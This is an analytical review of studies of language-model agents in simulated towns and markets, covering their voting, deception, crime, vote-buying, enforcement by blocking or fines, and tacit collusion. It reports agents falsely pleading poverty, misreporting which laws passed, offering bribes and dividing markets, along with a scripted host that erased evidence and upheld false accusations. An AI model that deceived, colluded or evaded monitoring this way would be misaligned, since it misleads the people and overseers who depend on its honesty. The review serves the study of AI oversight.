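| Mixed | 59 | 63% | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | No votes cast | 0 |

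The percentages must be shares of individual votes, as Akkil and colleagues define them, and not shares of proposals, as Gizmodo treats them. Gizmodo reports that the Claude town passed 98% of its 58 proposals, but passing those 57 laws would have taken at least 342 votes, and the town cast only 332.

Claude's agents passed about a dozen measures on the first day. One was Flora's "Inaction Tax", meant to redistribute credits from inactive agents. Others required public research claims to be testable, gave agents trust scores and set up a market for exchanging credits. Some measures reflected the roles in the agents' prompts, including Flora's tax and a later article that made agents accountable for their wagers, Kade's speciality.

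Akkil and colleagues do not report whether anyone collected the inaction tax. They acknowledge that a constitution only declares rules and that counting its articles does not measure compliance. Altera's researchers could at least compare the tax rate in their village with what the agents put into the chest.

The company's two accounts also differ on the mixed town. In both, 55–85% of votes in favour counts as healthy, a lower share as gridlock and a higher share as rubber-stamping. In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues place the mixed town inside the healthy range and say it showed the strongest evidence of real debate. In the paper, they place it near the boundary with gridlock. Both descriptions may refer to the same number, since 63% is inside the range but closer to its lower end. The accounts conflict more clearly on participation, which was highest in Claude's town according to the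 blog post and in the mixed town according to the paper.

The healthy range does not fit the voting rule well. If 60% of agents voted for each proposal and 40% voted against, the town would count as healthy but never pass a law.

### Agreement or a lack of scrutiny

Near-unanimous voting in the Claude town could mean that the agents agreed or that they approved whatever came up. Akkil and colleagues' blog post describes a "rubber-stamp dynamic" with little meaningful dissent, but their paper says the number of votes suggests active engagement and classifies the town as "stable deliberative governance". The criteria for that label are continuous voting, a surviving population, few violations and visible new rules, all of which a town could have without any deliberation.

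The voting rule hid some dissent, because a proposal passed automatically on its sixth vote in favour and the other three agents might never have voted. But this cannot account for the 98% figure. If three agents had opposed every proposal and all nine had voted in random order, each law would have collected between two and three votes against, on average, before it passed. The Claude town recorded only about seven votes against in the whole run.

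Claude's agents seem to have turned proposals down mostly by not voting. Their votes in favour, about 325, were enough to pass at most 54 of the 58 proposals, and their seven votes against could reject only one outright. At least three others must therefore have lapsed, been withdrawn or still been open when the run ended.

The prompt instructed agents to weigh each proposal critically and not to "simply vote 'for' everything". It also gave them an incentive to get proposals passed, because an accepted proposal restored its author's influence. All ten agents ran on the same model, so six votes in favour may have reflected little more than one independent judgement.

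Groups of agents running on a single model can still reject proposals. Rehm's agents rejected most catch limits and nearly all expulsions, but those laws threatened the voters' income or survival, and the ballot listed the effects. In Emergence World, a standard for testable claims demanded little of the residents, and the inaction tax threatened only agents that did nothing. Low stakes may explain the residents' agreement just as well as carelessness does.

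Researchers could separate the two by submitting a plainly harmful proposal and seeing whether it passed. They could also read the comments agents left on proposals before voting, to check whether any agent objected or persuaded an author to change the proposal.

### Credits, grants and the death of a peaceful town

Once an agent had spent its three starting credits on recharging, it needed more to survive. The one way to earn them listed in the constitution was to win a grant. Every few days, agents gathered at a landmark called the Victory Arch and presented their recent achievements, with evidence such as a blog post or a code log. The other agents voted on who deserved a grant, and could also choose nobody. An agent that won nothing could ask its neighbours for credits or steal them.

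All ten agents in the GPT-5-mini town died within a week, although there was almost no crime. Fewer than a quarter of the buildings had visits from three or more agents. The agents published 12 posts in total and declared about one of 90 possible relationships.

All ten agents ran out of energy, but Akkil and colleagues do not say whether the agents had any credits left. If they did, each one neglected to recharge. If they had spent them all, the town may have died partly because nobody organised grants, its lawful source of new credits.

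Claude's town was the most equal of the three with survivors. Akkil and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group holds everything. They also counted the credits that agents voluntarily gave one another.

| Town | Survivors | Gini coefficient | Credits given per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
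| Claude | 10 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.59 | 4.44 |

The gap between Claude and Gemini is too small to mean much, because with ten agents one unusually rich or poor resident can shift the coefficient noticeably. The mixed town's figure covers only its three survivors, not the seven agents who died. By the standard formula, the coefficient for three agents cannot exceed 0.67. A split of 90%, 10% and nothing gives 0.60, so one survivor probably held nearly all the credits.

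All the towns started with perfect equality, but inequality in the Claude town reached 0.48 despite its tax on inaction. This does not prove that the tax failed, because the grants rewarded successful agents and inequality might have grown further without the tax.

The number of credits given is also an ambiguous sign of a healthy economy. It excludes theft but includes gifts that an agent obtained by falsely claiming to be poor.

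### Lies in the town without crime

Claude's agents committed no crimes but told more confirmed lies than the agents in any other town. All 18 lies were false pleas of poverty. An agent would tell one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down without help, when it still had credits. The prompt included each agent's own balance every turn, so the agents probably knew their claims were false. It also included a rough credit bracket for every other resident, which may have given the neighbours some reason to doubt them.

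Akkil and colleagues used a classifier to flag suspected lies. They checked these against the credit ledger, which listed every transfer, theft and reward, and against the balances that the software reported when agents recharged or stole. For other claims, they used the logs of votes, proposals and actions.

| Town | Flags | False pleas of poverty | Other confirmed lies | Declared experiments | Not deception | Impossible to check |
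|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit confirmed that 39 of the 81 flagged statements were lies. The classifier was wrong about 14 others, including an open offer to buy a vote. Another 17 were claims that left no trace in the records, such as a boast about having rewritten the ledger.

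The remaining 11 flags came from two experiments that Claude's agents ran on their neighbours. In one, Anvil told Spark to publish a false claim on a blog or billboard so they could measure how residents reacted. The town's legal articles on falsifiability were intended to make public claims more reliable, but according to Akkil and colleagues, they rewarded this kind of work.

The Claude town's lead is less clear than the totals suggest. If the two experiments were among the roughly six episodes behind its flags, its 18 false pleas came from about four episodes. Grok's town produced four false pleas in the four days it lasted, which is close to the Claude town's daily rate.

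The timing of the lies supports running long experiments. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day, so a one-week test would have shown no crime or deception there.

The audit confirmed no lies by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. Claude's agents lied only in the all-Claude town, which doesn't fit well with the claim that bad neighbours corrupt safe agents. But the mixed town had only two Claude agents, and a handful of episodes among ten agents could easily have involved other roles.

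Some lies in the mixed town were about which laws had passed. Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" after the town had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after another proposal was rejected, a different agent declared that it had passed, although that agent had voted on it. Because the town's laws exist mainly as text, a false report of a law can have the same effect as a real law until someone reads the constitution.

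Akkil and colleagues also count talk of Lux as misinformation, because no such agent existed. But the official record listed the proposal to create Lux as carried out, so a resident who mentioned Lux may have believed the agent was real.

### Votes for sale

No article prohibited buying votes, and Flora's role included lobbying agents before votes and using its resources to build loyalty. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, although the town had only ten proposals. They also made five offers to pay someone to harm or pressure a third agent.

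These offers led to almost no deals. To confirm a purchase, Akkil and colleagues looked for an explicit offer, a payment and a vote in favour of the buyer's proposal. They count two deals across all five towns. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome promised to vote for each other's proposals and did so, without payment. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for its vote but returned them, declaring that "the Signal is not for sale", and never delivered the vote. Because the second case was a refusal, only one deal was completed.

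No bribe to harm a third agent succeeded either. Each time, the promised payment never arrived, the recipient voted the other way, or someone returned the money. Seyedin and colleagues also found that most of the deals they traced in their elections were not fulfilled.

The attempts to buy votes probably failed for practical reasons more than because the agents were honest. Whoever paid or voted first had to trust the other side, because no court would enforce the deal. Grok's agents were also short of credits and time. The lack of enforceable contracts may therefore have protected the votes from corruption. If so, a reliable system for enforcing agreements could make vote-buying easier unless it excluded such deals.

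### Mira's vote

The town's most serious power was removing an agent. In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues report that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after governance and Mira's relationships had broken down. Mira's diary called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The news site Verdict reports that the company described the case as the first recorded instance of an AI agent "choosing to self-terminate".

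According to ThePrint, Mira was in the mixed town and ran on Gemini. Mira and Flora had declared each other romantic partners and burned down the town hall, a pier and an office tower. They committed most of the town's crimes.

Given this record, "self-termination" is misleading. A decisive vote is the one that carries a proposal over the threshold, so other agents must already have supported Mira's removal. If all ten residents were still alive, six others had supported it. The town may have been expelling an arsonist who agreed to go. Akkil and colleagues do not publish the proposal or the tally, and the paper does not mention the vote, so readers cannot tell whether the removal was meant as a punishment.

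The diary entry is weak evidence of a wish to die. The prompt encouraged agents to keep a diary and record "existential truths" about themselves. A model playing a character in a failing town could write such a line because it suits the story. Some agents in Rehm's fishery, a less dramatic setting, also voted for their own removal.

### Whether voting restrained the agents

More self-government did not consistently go with less crime. Claude's town passed the most laws and had no crime. But the mixed town submitted more proposals than Claude's, and Gemini's agents also added to their constitution, yet both towns had hundreds of crimes. GPT-5-mini's agents passed no laws and committed almost no crimes.

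Claude's agents did not need their new laws to behave peacefully either. They committed no crimes even in the first hours, before they had passed many laws, and the laws that Akkil and colleagues describe concern inactivity, research and wagers, not theft or violence. A more likely explanation is that a cooperative model's agents both support one another's proposals and don't steal one another's credits, without either behaviour causing the other.

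The study could not separate these possibilities because every town had the same town hall. The researchers varied the model, while the agents chose how much to vote and how often to steal. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models.

A direct test would run one model several times with the town hall open and several times with it closed. Another set of runs could give the agents Claude's 32 articles as a finished text. If Gemini's agents were more peaceful under laws they had passed than under the same laws handed to them, that would support Ostrom's view that people are more likely to follow rules they helped make. If both groups kept burning buildings, what the laws said and who wrote them would matter less than whether anything enforced them.

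Removal by vote is different because a deleted agent cannot offend again, whatever the other agents think of the law. Akkil and colleagues describe only one removal, Mira's, and do not give its date, so readers cannot check whether crime fell afterwards.

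## CoordX World: blocking crimes compared with punishing them

None of the five towns in Emergence World enforced its criminal law, so the experiment could not show the effect of enforcement. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues published a test of that effect in CoordX World, a rebuilt version of the town. They used one model throughout and varied whether an agent that called a tool for a crime faced no consequence, received a punishment, or had the call refused by the software. Their four studies total 79 runs. They pre-registered each study, fixing its hypotheses and conditions in writing before the main runs began.

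### A smaller and faster town

Emergence AI had not released the software that ran its town, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues had to write their own. Their town had the same ten residents, but only 25 places and 39 tools. Four were for crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings. A run lasted two or three simulated days, and each living agent took one turn per simulated hour. To fit the shorter runs, the researchers made time-based rules five times faster, so an agent's energy fell from 100 to zero in six hours. An agent that stayed at zero for ten hours died. A town counted as collapsed if fewer than five agents were alive at the end.

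Every agent ran on Grok 4.20 without reasoning, because the older Grok model from Emergence World was no longer available. The researchers adjusted the rules in pilot runs to make their town without enforcement more like the original Grok town, so the resemblance between the two does not independently confirm the earlier results. In the first pilots, every agent ran out of energy, so the researchers added paid work. They also judged from the original logs that crime had brought offenders nothing of value, and made it profitable from the second study onwards. Most crimes in CoordX World were intimidation, which Akkil and colleagues left out of their definition of crime. The results are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of enforcement than for predicting what would happen in the original town.

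The studies compared five main conditions:

| Condition | What happens when an agent calls a crime tool |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | The crime succeeds and has no legal consequence |
| Records only | The crime succeeds and enters a signed record |
| Punishment with uncertain proof | The crime succeeds, and a correct report may bring a sanction |
| Punishment with certain proof | The crime succeeds, and every correct report brings a sanction |
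| Blocking | The call fails and nothing happens to the victim |

With uncertain proof, the chance that a report succeeded ranged from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. Certain proof came from the signed entry that each action left in the record.

Blocking used the same signed entries but checked them before the action took effect. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes the rules for this check as a "type", a short document that specifies how to read part of a shared record and what each party may do there. A type can take into account which tool an agent called and how often it has done so before, so it can forbid punching altogether or allow only a fixed number of punches.

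### Records without consequences

The first study had three runs per condition, each lasting three days. It did not test punishment, but it included four versions of blocking that allowed some crime, with limits based on Australian victimisation rates multiplied by 1, 10, 30 or 100.

| Condition | Crimes per run, average and range | Blocked attempts per run | Runs that collapsed, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
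| No enforcement | 12.3 (0–33) | 0 | 2 |
| Records only | 8.7 (3–20) | 0 | 1 |
| Blocking | 0 | 29.0 | 1 |
| Allowance × 1 | 1.3 (1–2) | 12.0 | 1 |
| Allowance × 10 | 7.0 (6–9) | 11.0 | 0 |
| Allowance × 30 | 12.3 (0–31) | 24.7 | 1 |
| Allowance × 100 | 5.3 (1–13) | 0 | 2 |

Signed records had no clear effect on crime. Average crime was somewhat lower than without enforcement, but individual runs varied too widely for the difference to mean much. Nothing in this condition used the records to stop or punish anyone. The prompts described each condition truthfully, so the agents were told about the records, but there is no sign that this restrained them, although three runs could easily miss a modest effect.

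Blocking stopped every crime, as its design guaranteed. Anchor, the mediator whose role called for conflict, made 73 of the 87 blocked attempts. One of the three towns with blocking still collapsed, with three agents alive, because agents ran out of energy. Some agents in the study kept working but stopped recharging, and died while they still had credits.

The versions with allowances never exceeded them. The largest allowance was so generous that it never blocked anything, yet the towns that had it saw fewer crimes than the towns with the next largest. The rules cannot explain this difference, so it illustrates how much results vary by chance.

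### More crime with punishment than without

To prevent needless deaths in the second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues made agents recharge automatically at zero energy if they had credits. They also rewarded crime. A punch or a threat earned 80 points of Influence, which raised an agent's pay for work, and a theft could bring up to 40 credits. They tried three levels of reward and chose the lowest that produced at least ten crimes a day in a town without enforcement.

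Each main condition had five runs of three days. The table gives totals for all five and separates Anchor from the other nine agents.

| Condition | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
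| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The towns with punishment had more crime than those without enforcement, but this does not show that punishment increased crime. The five runs with certain proof had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, so one unusually violent run could account for the entire increase in that condition. The increase also came entirely from one agent, Anchor. The other nine agents committed about half as many crimes with uncertain proof as without enforcement, and about a quarter as many with certain proof.

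These nine agents had few sanctions to learn from. Agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they made only 43 reports for 267 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 for 260 when it was certain. The nine may have committed fewer crimes because of what the prompt told them about punishment, or by chance.

Blocking again stopped all crime, and none of the towns that used it collapsed. The two studies give no consistent evidence that blocking changed what the agents were inclined to do. In this study, agents in the towns with blocking attempted only 37 crimes, far fewer than the 191 committed in the towns without enforcement, which might suggest that agents stop trying once they know that a crime will fail. In the first study, however, they attempted 87 crimes with blocking, compared with 37 committed without enforcement.

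The researchers also ran towns in which Influence had no effect, which removed much of the benefit of punching or threatening someone. Crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. Agents that committed crimes for the reward should have committed fewer when the reward was worthless, so most of the crime probably had another cause, such as Anchor's role.

### Easier reports and better proof

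The second study barely tested punishment because few victims reported crimes. In the third, agents could report a crime from anywhere. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the two forms of punishment in five pairs of two-day runs.

| Total over five runs | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine | 28 | 11 |
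| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Proven reports per 100 crimes | 14 | 31 |

Agents now made about one report for every three crimes in both conditions. With certain proof, only three reports failed, and none of them matched a crime. Signed records therefore made sanctions much more likely for reported crimes, but not for unreported ones.

The evidence that better proof reduced crime is weaker. Towns with certain proof had less crime in four of the five pairs, but a result at least this favourable would occur about 19% of the time if proof made no difference. The third study also had no towns without enforcement. Such towns averaged 12.7 crimes a day in the second study, while towns in the third averaged 15.4 with uncertain proof and 11.8 with certain proof. The runs differed in length, so this comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that easier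 reporting made punishment much better than no enforcement.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the fall from 154 crimes to 118 to the other nine agents, not to Anchor. But their totals imply that Anchor accounted for 19 of the 36 fewer crimes. The nine did change more proportionally, as their crimes fell by 61% and Anchor's by 15%.

Punishment itself can hardly explain the change among the nine, because Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study and the others received only three. They may have learned from what happened to Anchor, or they may have responded to their prompts, where they were told that proof was certain in one condition and only possible in the other.

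Evidence from a related model makes the second explanation plausible. Okamoto and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast, among other models, as a company's purchasing assistant. When the prompt mentioned an environmental regulation in neutral terms, the model chose a certified supplier in 60% of trials. Adding that a small fine was possible but unlikely cut this to 8%. When the prompt also mentioned that another company had been fined, compliance rose to 92%. The experiment never fined anyone, so these changes came from the text alone.

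Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest, but did not run, a test to separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. Researchers would give the vaguer prompt to agents in a town where proof is certain. If crime stayed low, the sanctions or the sight of them would be the more likely reason for the town's low crime, whereas a rise would make the announcement the more likely reason.

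Anchor showed little response to either. After a sanction, the median time until the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Agents reoffended after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time for another crime. Anchor averaged about one crime every two hours, so the short gap is roughly what one would expect if sanctions had no effect, and it does not mean that they provoked Anchor.

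This is a hard but narrow test of deterrence, because nearly all the sanctions fell on Anchor, an agent whose role called for conflict. Fines did restrain agents in a simulated market, where they reduced the profit the agents were told to seek. Anchor's instructions gave it no comparable reason to avoid punishment. The sanction also left Anchor free to act on its next turn. A suspension could have stopped it regardless of its motives, but the studies did not include one.

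### Whether crime still paid

Hyland-Wood and colleagues offer a second explanation for the continuing crime: the expected punishment was too small. They estimate that an act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence and that a proven report cost the offender 210. In Becker's formula, the chance of punishment is now the product of two rates, the share of crimes that agents report, r, and the chance that a report succeeds, q. Crime stops paying when

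r × q × 210 ≥ 80.

When proof is certain, every report succeeds (q = 1). At the observed reporting rate of about 33%, the expected loss was 0.33 × 210 = 69 points, still less than the gain. When proof was uncertain, reports of intimidation succeeded 48.6% of the time, so the expected loss was only 34 points.

Solving for r gives the reporting rate at which crime would no longer pay:

- **Certain proof:** 80 / 210 = 0.381, so agents would have to report at least 38.1% of crimes.
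- **Uncertain proof:** 80 / (0.486 × 210) = 0.784, so they would have to report at least 78.4%.

Deterrence therefore requires half the reporting rate when proof is certain. The town with certain proof was quite close to the required rate. If every crime had the same gain and penalty as intimidation, deterrence would have required proven reports for 45 of its 118 crimes, and 36 had them. When proof was uncertain, it succeeded only 30% of the time for punching. The same penalty would then be too low even if victims reported every punch, because the expected loss could not exceed 63 points.

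Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that the results agree with Becker's account, because the gain from crime outweighed the punishment and crime continued. But the gain outweighed the punishment for all ten agents, and nine of them committed little crime. There is also no clear sign that agents responded to the gain in the towns where Influence had no effect. Nine more proven reports would have raised the punishment to the threshold, but there is little reason to expect that Anchor would then have stopped.

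### Attacks on agents that report crimes

Punishment depends on victims and witnesses reporting crimes, which may expose them to further attacks. In the second study, offenders committed 28 crimes against agents that had reported them when proof was uncertain and 33 when it was certain, though 25 of the 33 occurred in a single run. In the third study, the corresponding totals were 15 and 17. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe these crimes as retribution.

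The totals alone are not enough to establish that motive. Attacks on reporters made up between 10% and 14% of all crimes in each condition, so making a report did not protect an agent from attack. But an offender that picked victims at random from nine neighbours would attack each one 11% of the time, so even a single reporter in each town could have suffered about this many crimes by chance. However, the totals include crimes from before anyone made a report, which makes the share of attacks on reporters look smaller than it was afterwards. Comparing how often an agent was attacked before and after its report would be a better test of the motive.

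*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests encouraging agents to report violations by offering a bounty for each report that an overseer confirms. In CoordX World, when proof was certain, reporting had to rise only from 33% to 38% to reach the threshold, so a modest bounty might have been enough. But a bounty also rewards false accusations if the overseer is careless or dishonest. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that a system for agents' reports needs both verification and protection against abuse.

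*Breaking the Secret* (2026) addresses both risks for robots that collude. A robot must pay a deposit to make a report and loses it if the report proves unfounded. If the report is correct, the system penalises the whistleblower along with the other colluders, so that outsiders cannot tell which robot informed. It also rewards the whistleblower from the colluders' confiscated deposits. This disguise would not work for most victims in CoordX World, because an agent that Anchor had just threatened could hardly pass as its accomplice, and Anchor would probably know who had complained. Blocking avoids the problem because it does not depend on anyone's report.

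### When the host is dishonest

In the first three studies, a single honest program checked every action and judged every report. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that these studies did not need the protocol they had designed. An ordinary central log could have provided the proof, and an ordinary filter could have blocked the crimes. The fourth study is therefore the most relevant to the case for the protocol.

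The ten agents belonged to three organisations. Organisation C had four agents, including Anchor, while A and B had three each. Every town blocked crimes and punished any that got through. In half the towns, C hosted the platform, so it ran the block, kept the only log and judged the reports. In the other half, each organisation kept its own copy of the signed record and checked the entries itself, and an action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own approved it.

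Each arrangement had five runs in which host C was honest and five in which it cheated. When it cheated, C let its own agents commit crimes, erased the evidence and falsely accused the agents of A and B. The researchers scripted this behaviour rather than leaving it to a model.

| Platform | Organisation C | Crimes | Blocked attempts | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central host | Honest | 0 | 69 | None made |
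| Central host | Cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record | Honest | 0 | 88 | None made |
| Shared record | Cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Central blocking worked as well as the shared record while the host was honest. Under the cheating host, Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 32 against agents of A and B and 39 against agents of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 complaints about crimes, and the host upheld none. It upheld all 55 false accusations, each of which led to a sanction on an innocent agent, so agents of A and B were harmed more often by the host's sanctions than by Anchor's crimes.

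The result for the shared record follows mostly from its design. C could not approve its own agents' crimes, and the other organisations found no evidence for its false accusations. The study confirms that the software worked as intended against the cheats it was built to resist. It did not test two organisations cheating together, or one organisation refusing the others' lawful actions, which it could do in principle because every action needs its approval. The agents had no way to attack the protocol, and the researchers, acting honestly, still controlled the program that carried out approved actions.

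The agents' behaviour was less predictable. Agents of A and B filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to give up on reports that led nowhere. Crimes against them rose much less, from 11 to 21. They also did not strike back more often under the cheating host, where they made five blocked attempts at crimes against C's agents, compared with six under the honest host. No agent proposed removing any of C's agents from the town.

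The researchers conclude that agents cannot be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host, but these agents had little chance to show otherwise. Their prompts still included assurances that crime tools were refused and reported crimes were proven, and each run lasted only two days. An agent that believed the first assurance would see no point in trying to retaliate. Agents that could read the results of earlier complaints and discuss them for two weeks might have lost confidence in the host.

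Because the cheating was scripted, the study also cannot show how often a model in charge of a platform would abuse its position. S P and Kumaraguru provide some evidence that models abuse authority without a script. Their GPT-5 mini agents kept breaking rules in official roles after the researchers removed the political labels from the prompts, and the agents showed a similar pattern in a simulated stock market.

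### The cost and limits of blocking

Blocking in CoordX World removed four tools that a peaceful agent did not need. Real tools are seldom so easy to separate into harmful and harmless. An agent may use the same payment tool to pay a bill and to send a bribe, and a rule strict enough to stop every bribe could also stop some legitimate payments. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how much blocking hindered honest agents. They cite CaMeL, a security system for single agents that limits what an agent can do with untrusted data. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

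Blocking also did not restrict what agents could say, and the studies did not count insults, lies or plots that agents carried out through permitted messages. Blocking the four crime tools would not have stopped agents in the original Claude town from falsely pleading poverty.

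## A two-firm market: a written ban on collusion compared with fines

Collusion between firms is hard to block because it can consist of individually lawful production decisions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether sanctions could restrain it instead. They had pairs of language models run competing firms under three regimes: no rules, a written ban on collusion, and a public system of warnings, fines and suspensions. Unlike Anchor in CoordX World, the firms had a reason to avoid sanctions, because they were prompted to maximise long-run profit.

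### The gain from dividing the market

The game is a form of Cournot competition, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total output sets the price. Two firms make two goods, A and B. If the firms together produce Q units of a good, its price in dollars is

P = 100 − Q/2.

Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50. Firm 2's costs are the reverse. Each firm can produce up to 100 units per round.

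Suppose the firms compete, and call their outputs of good A q₁ and q₂. Firm 1's profit on A is (100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁, which is highest when

q₁ = 60 − q₂/2.

Firm 2 pays $10 more per unit, so its best output is q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both conditions hold when Firm 1 makes 46.7 units and Firm 2 makes 26.7. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. The price is $63.30. Good B gives the same result with the firms' positions reversed. Each firm therefore earns about $1,089 on its cheaper good and $356 on the other, for a total of about $1,444 per round.

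If each firm instead makes only its cheaper good, Firm 1 earns (60 − q₁/2) × q₁ on A, which is highest at 60 units. The price rises to $70, and the firm earns $30 × 60 = $1,800. Dividing the market brings each firm about $356 more per round, while buyers pay more and get fewer goods.

The firms can sustain this arrangement without communicating. If Firm 1 broke it by making 20 units of B, it would earn an extra $200 that round and cut Firm 2's profit from $1,800 to $1,200. But if Firm 2 responded by competing for both goods, Firm 1 would earn $356 less in every later round than if it had kept to the division. A firm that expects this response has a reason to stay out of the other's market.

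Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) designed the game in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* and found that several models divided the market without communicating. In one of their GPT-4.1 runs, each good ended up with a single producer. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73% of its competitive level in that run, close to the 67% that full division would give.

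### A written ban and a ladder of sanctions

Under the written ban, each firm's prompt prohibited coordinating output, specialising in some products while leaving others to competitors, and restricting output to raise prices. It also included an instruction to compete independently and a warning that the firm's decisions "may be monitored". Violations carried no penalty.

The enforced regime used two programs, neither of them a language model. The first, called the Oracle, checked the firms' published quantities for four patterns: sudden changes in the same direction, outputs that stayed unusually similar, a good dominated by one firm, and a firm concentrating on one good. When it found a suspicious pattern, the second program, the Controller, could move the firm up a ladder of sanctions:

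- **A warning** cost the firm nothing.
- **A fine** took 35% of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
- **A suspension** forced the firm's production to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expired with time. A fined firm could earn a credit by keeping its production diversified for two rounds, then use it to lower its fine by one step. The software withheld this relief while the market remained too concentrated. This ladder of penalties resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting communities.

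Every round, each firm received a notice giving its own status, the other firm's status and advice on recovery. The advice was to "diversify across commodities" and avoid lasting specialisation.

### What fine would deter collusion

If p is the chance of a fine and S is its size, Becker's condition for deterring a firm that gains $356 a round is

p × S ≥ 356.

The table applies the three fine rates to a profit of $1,800.

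| Fine rate | Fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $630 | 56% |
| 75% | $1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | $1,800 | 20% |

These are the chances needed in each round. If the firms divide the market for many rounds and pay only one fine, that fine must exceed their gain from all those rounds. A single fine of $630 cancels the gain from less than two rounds, and a fine of $1,800 cancels the gain from about five.

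The Oracle could see every quantity, which made lasting specialisation easy to detect. The ladder of sanctions began with a warning that carried no fine, and in the runs with sanctions, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. The fines could therefore deter a firm that looked ahead, but a firm that considered only the current round had little reason to change course before its first fine.

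### Results of the three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each regime 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
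|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Main good's share of output, for the more specialised firm | 82% | 81% | 67% |

The shares of output are derived from the researchers' measure of specialisation. Firms under enforcement came close to the competitive figure of 64%. The small differences between the written ban and no rules could easily be due to chance.

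No run in any regime scored 0, because even a slight excess over the competitive benchmark counted as "mild" collusion. Nearly half the enforced runs received this rating, which may reflect little more than ordinary variation in output.

Enforcement was active in 81 of the 90 runs. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and rejected 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. Firms earned only 30 credits and used 24, which means that few fined firms used credits to return to good standing.

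The effect of the written ban varied between models, as the mean collusion levels show.

| Firms run by | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok only | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini only | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini only | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

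Enforcement lowered the level of collusion in all six pairings. The ban seems to have reduced collusion when Grok ran both firms and increased it when GPT-5 Mini did. Each figure comes from 15 runs, so some of this variation may be chance. Written rules had more effect on some of Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants, which obeyed a regulation even when the prompt mentioned no fine.

### Whether the fines made the difference

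The enforced regime added both fines and notices, so the comparison cannot show which of them changed the firms' behaviour. The notices repeatedly described what the Oracle was looking for and how to satisfy it. The written ban also prohibited specialisation but set no limit, which made it hard to follow, because even under competition nearly two thirds of each firm's output is its cheaper good. Under enforcement, a firm could tell from its status when it had specialised too much.

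A firm could also remain under threat from the notices when no fines followed. One GPT-5 Mini firm received a notice in round 25 stating that its penalty rate was 100% of profits, although it had last been fined in round 11. It had still not been credited with any clean rounds, so neither the threat nor the fines had changed its behaviour by then.

Two additional regimes would separate the effect of the notices from the effect of the fines. In one, firms would receive the same notices but pay no fines. In the other, the software would deduct the fines without explaining them.

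In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) made a similar comparison in a simpler market. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. Garra measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The table gives the results for a prompt that told firms not to undermine profitability.

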